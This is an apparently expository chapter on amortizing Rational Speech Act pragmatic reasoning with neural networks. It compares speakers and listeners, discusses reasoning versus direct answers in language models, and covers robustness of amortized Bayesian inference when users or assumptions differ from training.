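White and colleagues tried to obtain the benefit of these comparisons without making any, even in training. For a message u and a target w, their amortized speaker's loss was the listener's surprisal plus a cost for length:

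$$\ell(u) = -\log L_0(w \mid u) + C(u)$$

S1 also has a denominator, the sum over all alternatives. Writing Z(w) for that sum,

$$-\log S_1(u \mid w) = \alpha\,\ell(u) + \log Z(w)$$

Z(w) does not depend on which message the speaker chooses, and because the listener is fixed, training the speaker does not change it. The message with the lowest loss is therefore the one with the highest probability under S1, and the speaker can search for it without computing Z(w).

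Words are discrete, so a small change to the network's weights usually leaves the message unchanged and provides no gradient for training. White and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the network's score for each word and turns the scores into a smooth mixture of words. The listener receives only the top word in the mixture, but the gradient is calculated as if it had received the whole mixture. This makes the gradient slightly wrong, but it is still good enough to train on.

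They compared six speakers on two reference games with three images each. In ShapeWorld, every image contains one coloured shape, and computer-generated descriptions use a vocabulary of 15 words, so a program can list every utterance and run RSA in full. The other game uses the human color descriptions, whose vocabulary of about 1,400 words rules that out. The results were:

| Speaker | Alternatives per message | ShapeWorld | Colors |
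|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner that sees only the target | None | 73% | 67% |
| Captioner that sees all three images | None | Somewhat better | Somewhat better |
| Full RSA | Every utterance | Slightly above sample-and-rerank | Not feasible |
| Sample-and-rerank | 5 | Much better than the captioners | Above human descriptions |
| REINFORCE | None | Level with the first captioner | Failed to learn |
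| Amortized | None | Level with sample-and-rerank | 94% |

REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning method, which White and colleagues used for the speaker that learned only from whether the listener chose correctly.

The amortized speaker also adapted its messages to the context. In ShapeWorld, full RSA and the amortized speaker both wrote longer messages when the listener needed color and shape together, and mentioned color less often when shape alone was enough. The first captioner did neither, and sample-and-rerank did both only weakly. On the color data, people write more when the three colors are similar. Only the amortized speaker and the captioner that was given all three images also wrote significantly more in those cases.

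Sample-and-rerank can only choose among five candidates from a captioner that isn't given the distractors, so if no candidate mentions the distinguishing feature, reranking can't add it. The amortized speaker can produce any message, which may be why it outperformed a method that uses explicit reasoning. Message lengths are harder to compare, because White and colleagues gave the three RSA-based speakers very different length penalties, from 0.0001 for full RSA to 1 for sample-and-rerank.

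Another test excluded certain targets from training and used them in every test game. The excluded targets were red shapes in one version, squares in another, and five combinations, such as red circles and gray squares, in a third. The amortized speaker came closest to full RSA, followed by sample-and-rerank and REINFORCE. The captioner that saw all three images did poorly, which White and colleagues take as a sign that it had mostly memorized which descriptions go with which contexts.

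White and colleagues timed the speakers over 100 ShapeWorld games. The four that write a message in one go were about equally fast, and full RSA and sample-and-rerank took far longer. They call these timings "merely suggestive" because they had not optimized the slower methods. Sample-and-rerank with five candidates needs five runs of the captioner and five of the listener, but a graphics processor can do most of that in parallel. The speed advantage over sampling a few candidates could therefore be modest in practice. The hundredfold speed-up of the distilled rankings came from replacing an exact computation, where there was much more time to save.

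### Messages that only a network may understand

The amortized speaker's loss does not reward ordinary English. A string of words that no person would write scores as well as any other if the listener responds to it correctly, and training follows the listener's gradient toward such strings.

White and colleagues measured how far each speaker's messages drifted from human language by training a language model on the human color descriptions and calculating the average probability it gave to each word. The captioners' words scored high, sample-and-rerank's scored much lower, and the amortized speaker's scored lowest. Reranking can drift only so far because it chooses among captions that a captioner generated, while the amortized speaker has no such limit.

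The 94% is hard to interpret because all the judges were neural listeners. White and colleagues carefully split the training data into thirds: one for the speaker and its internal listener, one for a listener that decided when to stop training, and one for the listeners that judged the final messages. The speaker's success carried over to listeners trained on different data, but those listeners had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of descriptions, so they may well have shared the quirks that the speaker exploited.

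*On the Same Wavelength?* shows how much the choice of judge can matter, since it put the same clues to two language models and to people. Qwen3-32B wrote the clues, and its own estimates of how a listener would respond guided the RSA versions. The average distance between the judge's guess and the target was:

| Judge | Direct clue | Direct clue with RSA | Written reasoning with RSA | Clue by a person |
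|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

Both kinds of RSA clue beat the human clues when Qwen was the judge, but the human clues clearly won when people judged. Adding RSA to direct clues reduced the error by 6.7 points with Qwen as the judge and by 3.6 with people, so only about half of the improvement measured with Qwen carried over to people. These clues were short phrases drawn from a language model's ordinary output, and a speaker free to drift away from ordinary language could lose more of the improvement.

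One remedy is to give the literal speaker a small weight, as Andreas and Klein did. Their raters gave the resulting captions 4.8 out of 5 for fluency, the same as the literal speaker's. For the amortized speaker, one could add a small multiple of −log S0(u | w) to the loss, where S0 is the captioner. An unlikely sentence would then have to help the listener a great deal to offset the penalty.

### From speakers to listeners

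White and colleagues' shortcut does not transfer directly to a listener. A speaker can ignore Z(w) because it compares messages for a single hypothesis, but a listener compares hypotheses for a single message, and Z(w) differs across hypotheses. In the four-pattern game, Z(w) is the column sum of L0, and it determines each pattern's place in the ranking. Dropping Z(w) would therefore remove all of the listener's pragmatic reasoning.

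The trained speaker could still help indirectly by producing training data for a listener. But the speaker's loss is lowest when it always sends the single best message, and a listener trained on those messages is overconfident.

One extra term would fix this. If T(u | w) is the trained speaker's distribution over messages and H(T) its entropy, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[T\,\|\,S_1\big] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\ell(u)\big] - H(T) + \log Z(w)$$

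Since log Z(w) is still a constant, a speaker that minimizes α times the average loss minus its own entropy matches S1 exactly, again without listing any alternatives. For `0+1{1}`, always typing 01 scores 0.69, while S1's 60/40 mixture scores the minimum, 0.18. The entropy is easy to estimate because a network that generates text word by word also gives the probability of its output. White and colleagues did not need the entropy term because they only wanted the speaker to communicate.

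Such a speaker could supply training pairs for a listener in domains where computing S1 takes too much compute. It would still need some constraint to keep its English from drifting away from ordinary usage. A listener can't drift on its own, because its input comes from people and its output is a choice among given hypotheses, but one trained on a drifted speaker would learn to interpret words differently from how its users mean them.

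### Combining a network with explicit reasoning

A system can use different methods for different steps or queries. For example, it can amortize only the speaker and compute the listener from it with Bayes' rule, as Monroe and colleagues did with their color speaker. This requires running the speaker once for each hypothesis, but it doesn't require enumerating alternative utterances. A reference game with three objects takes only three runs per query, while the grid domain would take 17,976.

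Another option is for an amortized listener to propose a few hypotheses and for a short computation to correct their probabilities. The standard way is importance sampling. The system draws hypotheses from q(w | u) and gives each draw the weight

$$\frac{S_1(u \mid w)\,P(w)}{q(w \mid u)}$$

The weights are then scaled to sum to one. Suppose that, given 01, the network assigns equal probability to `0+1{1}` and `0+1*`, and ten draws include five of each. S1 types 01 with probability 0.60 for the first pattern and 0.21 for the second, so the corrected probability of `0+1{1}` is 0.74, the same as in L1.

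The correction fails if the network is overconfident. If the network gives `0+1{1}` a probability of 0.99, ten draws will all be that pattern about 90% of the time, and the corrected probability will then be 1. A network that spreads probability too widely is a much better starting point. Alternatively, the system can compute S1 for each of the network's ten highest-ranked hypotheses, so the right one only has to be among those ten. A distilled ranking could provide the list, and computing S1 would resolve any cycles among the top ten programs.

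White and colleagues suggest a different combination, in which a model uses its trained network for most queries and returns to full reasoning in novel situations. They connect this to evidence that the time people take to make the same kind of pragmatic inference varies widely. They did not build such a model, but its running time can be estimated from the invented example. Sending 5% of queries to the exact recursion would raise the average time from 0.01 to 0.51 seconds, with nearly all of that spent on the 5%. The break-even point would rise only from about 3,600 queries to 3,800.

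It is hard to know when to switch. The network's confidence is an unreliable signal, because an overconfident network is confident in the cases that most need checking. Language models are also overconfident. In *On the Same Wavelength?*, their guesses were generally more concentrated than those of the people who heard the same clues.

### Written reasoning and direct answers

Writing out its reasoning before answering a pragmatic question takes a language model many times as much computation as answering directly. On the clue-interpreting task in *On the Same Wavelength?*, written reasoning generally improved accuracy, especially for weaker models. When RSA was added to both methods, average error was lower with written reasoning than with direct answers, at 12.9 points instead of 15.5 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 10.1 instead of 11.0 for Qwen3-32B. Adding RSA to written reasoning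 did not help listeners further, perhaps partly because the reasoning often compared alternative clues already.

Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, report much larger differences for small models. Their task was to decide whether an indirect reply means yes or no, as when someone asks whether a neighbourhood is busy and hears "It never sleeps". They fine-tuned three models either on the correct labels alone or on a written explanation followed by the label. GPT-4o-mini had written the explanations after seeing the right answers. The average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were:

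| Model | Before training | Labels only | Explanation and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.5 | 44.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 78.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 93.3 |

This is weaker evidence against direct answers than it looks, because the models trained to give them may have been undertrained. Training on labels made the Llama model worse and barely changed Qwen. The training was a single pass at a low learning rate, and a one-word label gives a model far less to learn from than a paragraph does.

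Another experiment by Sravanthi and colleagues supports this reading. They used preference training, which teaches a model to favour a right answer over a wrong one. With labels alone, this raised the scores of the models that answer directly to 67.9, 80.8 and 88.5. The gap between each model's best direct version and its best reasoning version is 14 points for Llama, five for Gemma and only one for Qwen. Adding explanations to the preference training lowered Gemma's score by four points.

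The benefit also seems to shrink in stronger models. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in a similar way as a baseline, again with explanations written by GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy on PragMega fell from 81.7% to 81.1%, and accuracy on Ludwig rose only from 82.7% to 83.2%, even though the training data included a version of Ludwig.

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on 1,886 English and Chinese questions about irony, humour, indirect requests and other implied meanings. The models answered directly, after general step-by-step reasoning, or after reasoning about what the speaker was thinking and intending. Where a model had a built-in reasoning mode, they switched it off or kept it to a minimum. Accuracy in English was:

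| Model | Direct | Step by step | About the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 93.5% | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2% | 82.9% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 73.7% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.8% | 67.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 58.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4% | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.0% | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.1% | 49.8% | 53.8% |

Step-by-step reasoning added less than one point on average, and reasoning about the speaker added about two. The averages for Chinese were similar. The best model did slightly worse with either kind of reasoning, so answering directly took less computation without losing accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning helped most with short indirect replies, adding 4.5 points on the same kind of question that Sravanthi and colleagues used.

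Reasoning about the speaker reduced the share of errors in which a model took the words literally, while general step-by-step reasoning slightly increased it. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that training on comparisons with alternative utterances helped more than training on general pragmatic reasoning.

The closest equivalent of distilling a pragmatic listener would be to train a model on its own reasoned answers with the reasoning deleted, and none of these studies did that. Sravanthi and colleagues' label-trained models come nearest, but their labels did not come from a reasoning model, and a yes-or-no label doesn't show how certain the answer is. A better target would be the share of, say, 32 reasoned responses that reach each answer.

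The break-even formula gives the number of queries needed to recover the computation spent preparing such data. Each direct answer saves roughly the computation of writing one response, and each training question requires at least one response. With one response per question, the system therefore breaks even after about as many queries as it had training questions, not counting the fine-tuning itself. With 32 responses per question, it needs 32 times as many queries. A widely used assistant would soon recover the computation in either case, provided that its direct answers were nearly as accurate as its reasoned ones.

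## Speakers and inputs outside the training distribution

The break-even calculations assume that a network keeps receiving the kind of query it trained on. Real use can differ from the training data in three ways: the listener may encounter new objects or programs, the assumptions behind L1 (the alternatives, the prior or alpha) may change, or the person may not choose her words as S1 does. For new objects or new assumptions, a designer can recompute exact L1, though the query will be slow, but a trained network keeps the assumptions of its training data. If the speaker differs from S1, exact L1 is wrong as well.

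### The string 01 under changed conditions

The table returns to the four-pattern game, with a user who types 01 and a network that learned L1's answers under the original settings. It gives the probability of `0+1{1}`. The correct value is the posterior for the actual users.

| Change | Correct value | Exact L1, recomputed | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| A fifth pattern, `01+`, joins the four | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
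| The string 00 is no longer available | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| `0+1*` becomes three times as common as `0+1{1}` | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Alpha is 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| The speaker picks true strings at random | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The speaker types 01 whenever it matches | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The new pattern matches a 0 followed by one or more 1s, so 01 is the only string a user could type for it. L1 therefore gives the new pattern a probability of 0.60. A network with one output for each of the four old patterns can't give it any probability.

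In most rows, the network's first choice is still good and only its confidence is off. Its first choice is wrong when the new pattern appears and when the prior changes.

The random speaker is a borderline case because she behaves like S1 with alpha at zero. A designer who knew this could set alpha to zero and get 0.67. But no positive alpha takes the answer below two thirds, so no setting of alpha suits the speaker who always types 01. A designer who knew that speaker's habit could account for it by putting a high enough cost on the other strings.

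A network handles new objects better if it takes the objects themselves as input. When White and colleagues kept certain colors and shapes out of training, their amortized speaker still came close to full RSA. A listener that read each pattern's text could likewise give `01+` some probability. To match L1, it would also have to adjust the relative probabilities of the old patterns, since adding `01+` raises the odds of `0+1{1}` over `0+1*` from 2.8 to 3.25. It can learn such adjustments only from training data in which the set of patterns varies.

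### Whether to assume that people are teaching

A designer usually has to guess how carefully users choose what they show a system. Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which guess is safer for a robot that learns a person's goal from demonstrations, in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* A literal human simply pursues the goal, while a pedagogic human chooses actions that will teach the robot that goal. A robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human it assumes.

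Milli and Dragan prove a ranking for any game in which the human and the robot share a payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, it is:

1. a pedagogic human with a pedagogic robot
2. a pedagogic human with a literal robot
3. a literal human with a literal robot
4. a literal human with a pedagogic robot

The proof relies on only two facts. First, each robot is the best response to the human it assumes, so neither human would do better with the other robot. Second, a human who tries to teach the literal robot does at least as well with it as a human who doesn't.

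The four-pattern game obeys the same ranking. Let the literal human pick matching strings at random, and let S1 be the pedagogic human. The average losses, in nats, are:

| Speaker | Listener that assumes random strings | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.694 | 0.704 |
| S1 | 0.596 | 0.587 |

The listener that assumes random strings is safer in the sense that its worst case is better, 0.694 against 0.704. But the theorem compares pairs with different humans, whereas a designer chooses only the listener, and so should compare how much each wrong assumption increases the loss with the same human. Here, wrongly assuming S1 increases it by 0.011 nats, and wrongly assuming a random speaker increases it by 0.009. These are nearly equal, and the proof doesn't determine which is larger. On this measure, a designer who thinks S1 is only slightly more likely than not should choose L1.

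The result also doesn't support using L0. Unlike L0, the literal robot accounts for how often a literal human would take each action. L0's losses are 0.827 with the random speaker and 0.775 with S1, both worse than those of the other two listeners.

The experimental evidence for the literal assumption is stronger than the theorem. Milli and Dragan reanalyzed demonstrations by 60 people who steered through small grids. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Tiles came in three colors, and each color was either safe or took away 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others knew that a learner would study their route and that they would also receive the points the learner later scored.

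The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot even with people who were teaching, though the difference was not significant.

One reason is that people varied. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the people in the teaching condition better than the literal model did. In simulation, this mix of people lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten points, to 90%, and hardly affected the literal robot's. The pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify.

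One version of the pedagogic robot used a model of people in which each action was equally likely to come from the pedagogic model or the literal model. This mixture predicted people's actions far better than either model alone, but it did not improve the robot's inferences.

Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small example. One meaning produces message *a* twice and *b* once, and another produces *b* twice and *c* four times. The first model of the speaker reproduces these frequencies exactly. The second reverses the frequencies of *b* and *c* for the second meaning. With a flat prior, the first model predicts the messages better, but the second gives a higher probability to the nine correct meanings, 0.148 against 0.125. (The paper prints an extra factor of two thirds in the second model's figure, which would reverse the result, but its own table gives 0.148.)

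The example depends on the flat prior, which is wrong because the second meaning occurs twice as often as the first. With the correct prior, the first model scores 0.148 and the second 0.128. Under the flat prior, the second model's error happens to compensate for the error in the prior. A more accurate speaker model can therefore make a listener worse when another of the listener's assumptions is wrong. Training a listener directly on pairs of utterances and meanings avoids this problem, because its loss measures the probability of the correct meanings.

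Programming by example gives the opposite result from the grids. PraX did much better with real users than its base network, which had learned from random examples and so corresponds to the literal robot. Those users saw a guess after every example and could respond to it, while the people in the grids demonstrated without feedback. Feedback may make the pragmatic assumption safe enough to use, but no study has compared the two settings directly.

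### Speakers and listeners at different levels

A speaker can also be more sophisticated than the listener expects. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated this in a reference game with colored shapes. Their speakers could name the target's color, its shape or both. S1 chose words for L0, while a deeper speaker, S2, chose words for the pragmatic listener, L1. (The paper labels L1 as L2 and S2 as S3.) Because L1 infers more than L0, S2's messages were shorter, averaging 1.09 words with four distractors, compared with 1.24 for S1.

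They trained one literal listener and then tested it with and without the recursion on top:

| Listener | Accuracy with S1 | Accuracy with S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Pragmatic | 85.6% | 81.2% |

Adding the recursion produced a statistically significant gain with S2, but of only 0.7 points. Switching to the more explicit speaker improved both listeners by more than four points. The network had learned the words imperfectly, so a second word gave it another chance to find the right object. For a system with a similar weakness, encouraging users to say a little more could help more than improving its reasoning.

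Naszádi and colleagues also varied the speaker that the listeners learned from. Learning from S1 instead of S2 raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% for literal listeners and from 83.2% to 84.8% for listeners that used the recursion throughout. Naszádi and colleagues conclude that listeners of any level learn better from explicit language. But S1 was also the speaker in all these tests, so listeners that had learned from it also had the advantage of a familiar speaker. Testing all the listeners with S2 as well would separate the effect of explicit language from that of familiarity.

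Real users also form a view of how much a machine can infer. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) studied the reverse case, in which a machine speaks and people listen. Its 114 participants monitored four simulated drones. When a participant already had reason to expect an alert about a particular drone, a voice assistant shortened the alert to, for example, "battery low", without saying which drone it meant. Participants understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as full ones, so most of them drew the expected inference.

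The experiment did not measure how people word their own requests. Das and colleagues cite a more relevant earlier finding that people interpreted the same ambiguous message less pragmatically when they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than an adult, although they rated ChatGPT's pragmatic ability highly. If people speak to machines with the same attitude, they will word their requests for a literal listener. That need not harm L1, since S1 by definition addresses L0, the literal listener. It would matter more for a listener trained on deeper speakers, who leave more unsaid.

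### How a network fails on unfamiliar data

In the table for the string 01, the network still gives L1's old answer. With longer or stranger inputs, it may not match even L1, because its training never constrained those answers. Researchers who train networks on scientific simulators call a mismatch between simulated and real data a simulation gap. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for such networks, warns that when there is a gap, a network's answer may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update of the assumed model.

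Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, measured the effect on a model of how quickly people make simple decisions. They replaced 10% of the simulated reaction times with very fast guesses, very slow responses or both. They then compared the network's posterior with that of a slow standard sampler, which they treated as the correct posterior under the same, now mistaken, model:

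| Data | Network's distance from the sampler's posterior | Distance between data summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontaminated | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Both | 1.90 | 2.33 |

Fast guesses increased the network's error more than tenfold. This is in addition to the error from using a model without guesses, which the sampler also has. Similarly, when a user does not behave like S1, exact L1 has error from the wrong speaker model, and an amortized listener has that error plus its own approximation error.

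The last column shows how Schmitt and colleagues detect the problem. Part of their network compresses each data set into a short list of numbers, and training pushes these summaries toward a standard bell-shaped distribution. After training, a statistical test checks whether the summaries of real data still follow that distribution. The test doesn't require correct answers, and it can run before anyone relies on the network's output.

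At a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected three faulty epidemic models 63%, 79% and almost 100% of the time from a single simulated outbreak. With five outbreaks, it detected all three almost every time. But the summary distance does not reliably indicate the size of the error. In an experiment with handwritten digits, one network had a summary distance of 1.59 and an average error of 0.42 on unusual handwriting styles. A second network, which also received the digit's label, had a distance of only 0.17 but an error of 0.90.

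For a pragmatic listener, this kind of test would detect strings unlike any that S1 types, but it would be slow to detect an unfamiliar speaker who types familiar strings. In the four-pattern game, the random speaker types the four strings with nearly the same frequencies as S1, so even the best possible test would need about 200 messages, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the speaker was random.

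A test that only checks how common each string is would miss some speakers who differ from those in training. Suppose that users who want `0+1{1}` switch from 01 to 001 in 10% of cases, and users who want `0+1*` switch from 001 to 01 equally often. Every string is then as common as before, but the correct probability of `0+1{1}` after 01 falls from 0.74 to 0.61. To detect this, the designer needs to know what users meant, for example from the programs they finally accept.

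### Training on real inputs without their meanings

A designer has to decide what a network should compute before repairing it. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three possible targets: the exact posterior of the assumed model, the posterior after correcting the data, and the posterior after correcting the prior.

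Some methods train a network to summarize real and simulated data in the same way, so that the summaries leave out whatever sets the real data apart. In tests, these methods helped against noise that the simulator left out, but they could fail when the prior was wrong. If the true answer is unlikely under the prior, the surprising part of the data is the evidence needed to overcome the prior, and the network has been trained to discard it.

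Such training might help a pragmatic listener with typing errors, but it could do harm if users began to want programs that were rare in the simulated data. Before using it, a designer would therefore need to know whether users' typing or the programs they wanted had changed.

Self-consistency training keeps the exact posterior as its target. For a pragmatic listener, it would use the fact that Bayes' rule makes the following ratio the same for every hypothesis that fits the utterance:

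$$\frac{S_1(u \mid w)\,P(w)}{q(w \mid u)} = P(u)$$

When the string is `01`, L1 gives a ratio of 0.204 for both `0+1{1}` and `0+1*`, which is how often S1 produces `01` overall. A network that assigned each pattern a probability of 0.5 would give 0.30 for `0+1{1}` and 0.11 for `0+1*`. The extra loss penalizes the variance of the ratio's logarithm. Computing it doesn't require knowing what the speaker meant, so unlabelled strings from real users can serve as training data.

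*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the likelihood is known, this loss has its minimum at the exact posterior, whatever inputs the designer uses. In a test of estimating the mean of a bell-shaped distribution, a network with ordinary training failed badly once the data lay two standard deviations from the center of the prior. Adding the self-consistency loss kept its estimates accurate well beyond that point. Training used 1,024 simulated observations, and adding as few as four unlabelled ones clearly improved the results. On air passenger traffic data from 15 European countries, the network trained with the added loss agreed closely with a standard sampler for all but one country, while the ordinary network was badly wrong for many.

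The proof requires a known likelihood. If a second network estimates the likelihood, the two networks can make matching errors that still satisfy the loss. In the extreme case Mishra and colleagues describe, the posterior network always returns the prior and the likelihood network treats all data as equally probable. In their experiments, the method still helped with an estimated likelihood, but less than with a known one.

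*Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports the same limit for networks that judge which of several models best explains some data. When the likelihood was known, estimates were nearly perfect on data like the unlabelled training data, and a small error remained on more extreme data. The benefits were inconsistent when the likelihood was not known.

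A listener for programming by example with complete lists can supply S1 as the likelihood. The proof no longer applies in ordinary language, where S1 itself comes from sampled alternatives or a speaker network. Even when self-consistency works perfectly, it only makes the network agree with L1, so it can correct answers to unfamiliar strings but not the error from assuming the wrong speaker.

### Remedies for a pragmatic listener

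A network can adjust to changed assumptions if it receives them as inputs. The designer varies alpha, the prior and the list of alternatives across simulated pairs, and gives the network these settings along with the utterance. By the loss identity, the network that minimizes the loss matches L1 under every combination of settings it trains on. It would output 0.62 when the input marks 00 as unavailable and 0.94 when the input sets alpha to 4.

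This works best for alternatives, because an interface usually controls what its users can type. Alpha describes the user, who can't be expected to supply it. Larger domains are also difficult to cover in training. Four strings allow 15 lists of alternatives, while the 343 examples in the grid domain allow about 10¹⁰³, so the network would have to generalize from a tiny fraction of them.

Training on a mixture of speakers removes the need to specify alpha. If half the training pairs come from S1 and half from the random speaker, the best network gives `0+1{1}` a probability of 0.70 after 01. Averaged over all messages, it loses less than 0.003 nats compared with the ideal listener for either speaker, whereas a listener that assumes the wrong speaker loses about 0.01. If the network receives several strings in a row, it can also learn to infer which speaker produced them.

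The mixture can also include mistakes. If 5% of messages are random slips, the probability of `0+1{1}` falls from 0.74 to 0.71, and the probability of each of the two patterns that 01 rules out rises from 0 to 0.015, so a user who mistypes could still recover. *BayesFlow 2* describes such corrupted simulations as trading some accuracy for much greater tolerance of bad data.

Mixtures protect only against the kinds of speaker that the designer thought to include. Adding a literal component to Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot did not help it with real people. Identifying the type of speaker can also fail when a user resembles none of the types in the mixture. Kucharský and colleagues found that when both candidate models were wrong, networks trained to output each model's probability directly were inaccurate, with or without self-consistency training. Estimating each model's evidence through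 its own posterior worked much better, although some bias remained on extreme data.

White and colleagues suggested falling back on explicit inference in novel situations, and Schmitt and colleagues propose something similar for data sets that fail their test. This suits new objects and changed alternatives, where L1 gives the right answer and only the network is out of date. If the speaker differs from S1, explicit inference takes longer and may be just as wrong. The explicit method also has to be fast enough to use. Pu and colleagues built their ranking for the larger set of regular expressions because exact L1 was too slow there, so that system can fall back only on sampling.

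The most direct way to handle variation between people is to adapt to each user. A system could record which examples a user gave for each program she accepted, estimate her alpha or her habits from that record, and pass the estimate to the network as an input. The grid experiment gives some reason to try this, because the best mixture of literal and pedagogic behavior differed considerably from person to person.

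But one user supplies little data. In the four-pattern game, reaching odds of 20 to 1 between S1 and the random speaker would take about 120 accepted programs, even with one known example for each. The record would also be biased, because it would omit the cases where the user gives up, which are the ones where the listener most needs correction. Users also adapt to the listener, as those who worked with L1 did, so a listener that changes with its user could keep making what she has learned about it out of date. An estimate of stable habits, such as always typing 01, would be safer to act on than one that follows her latest few examples.
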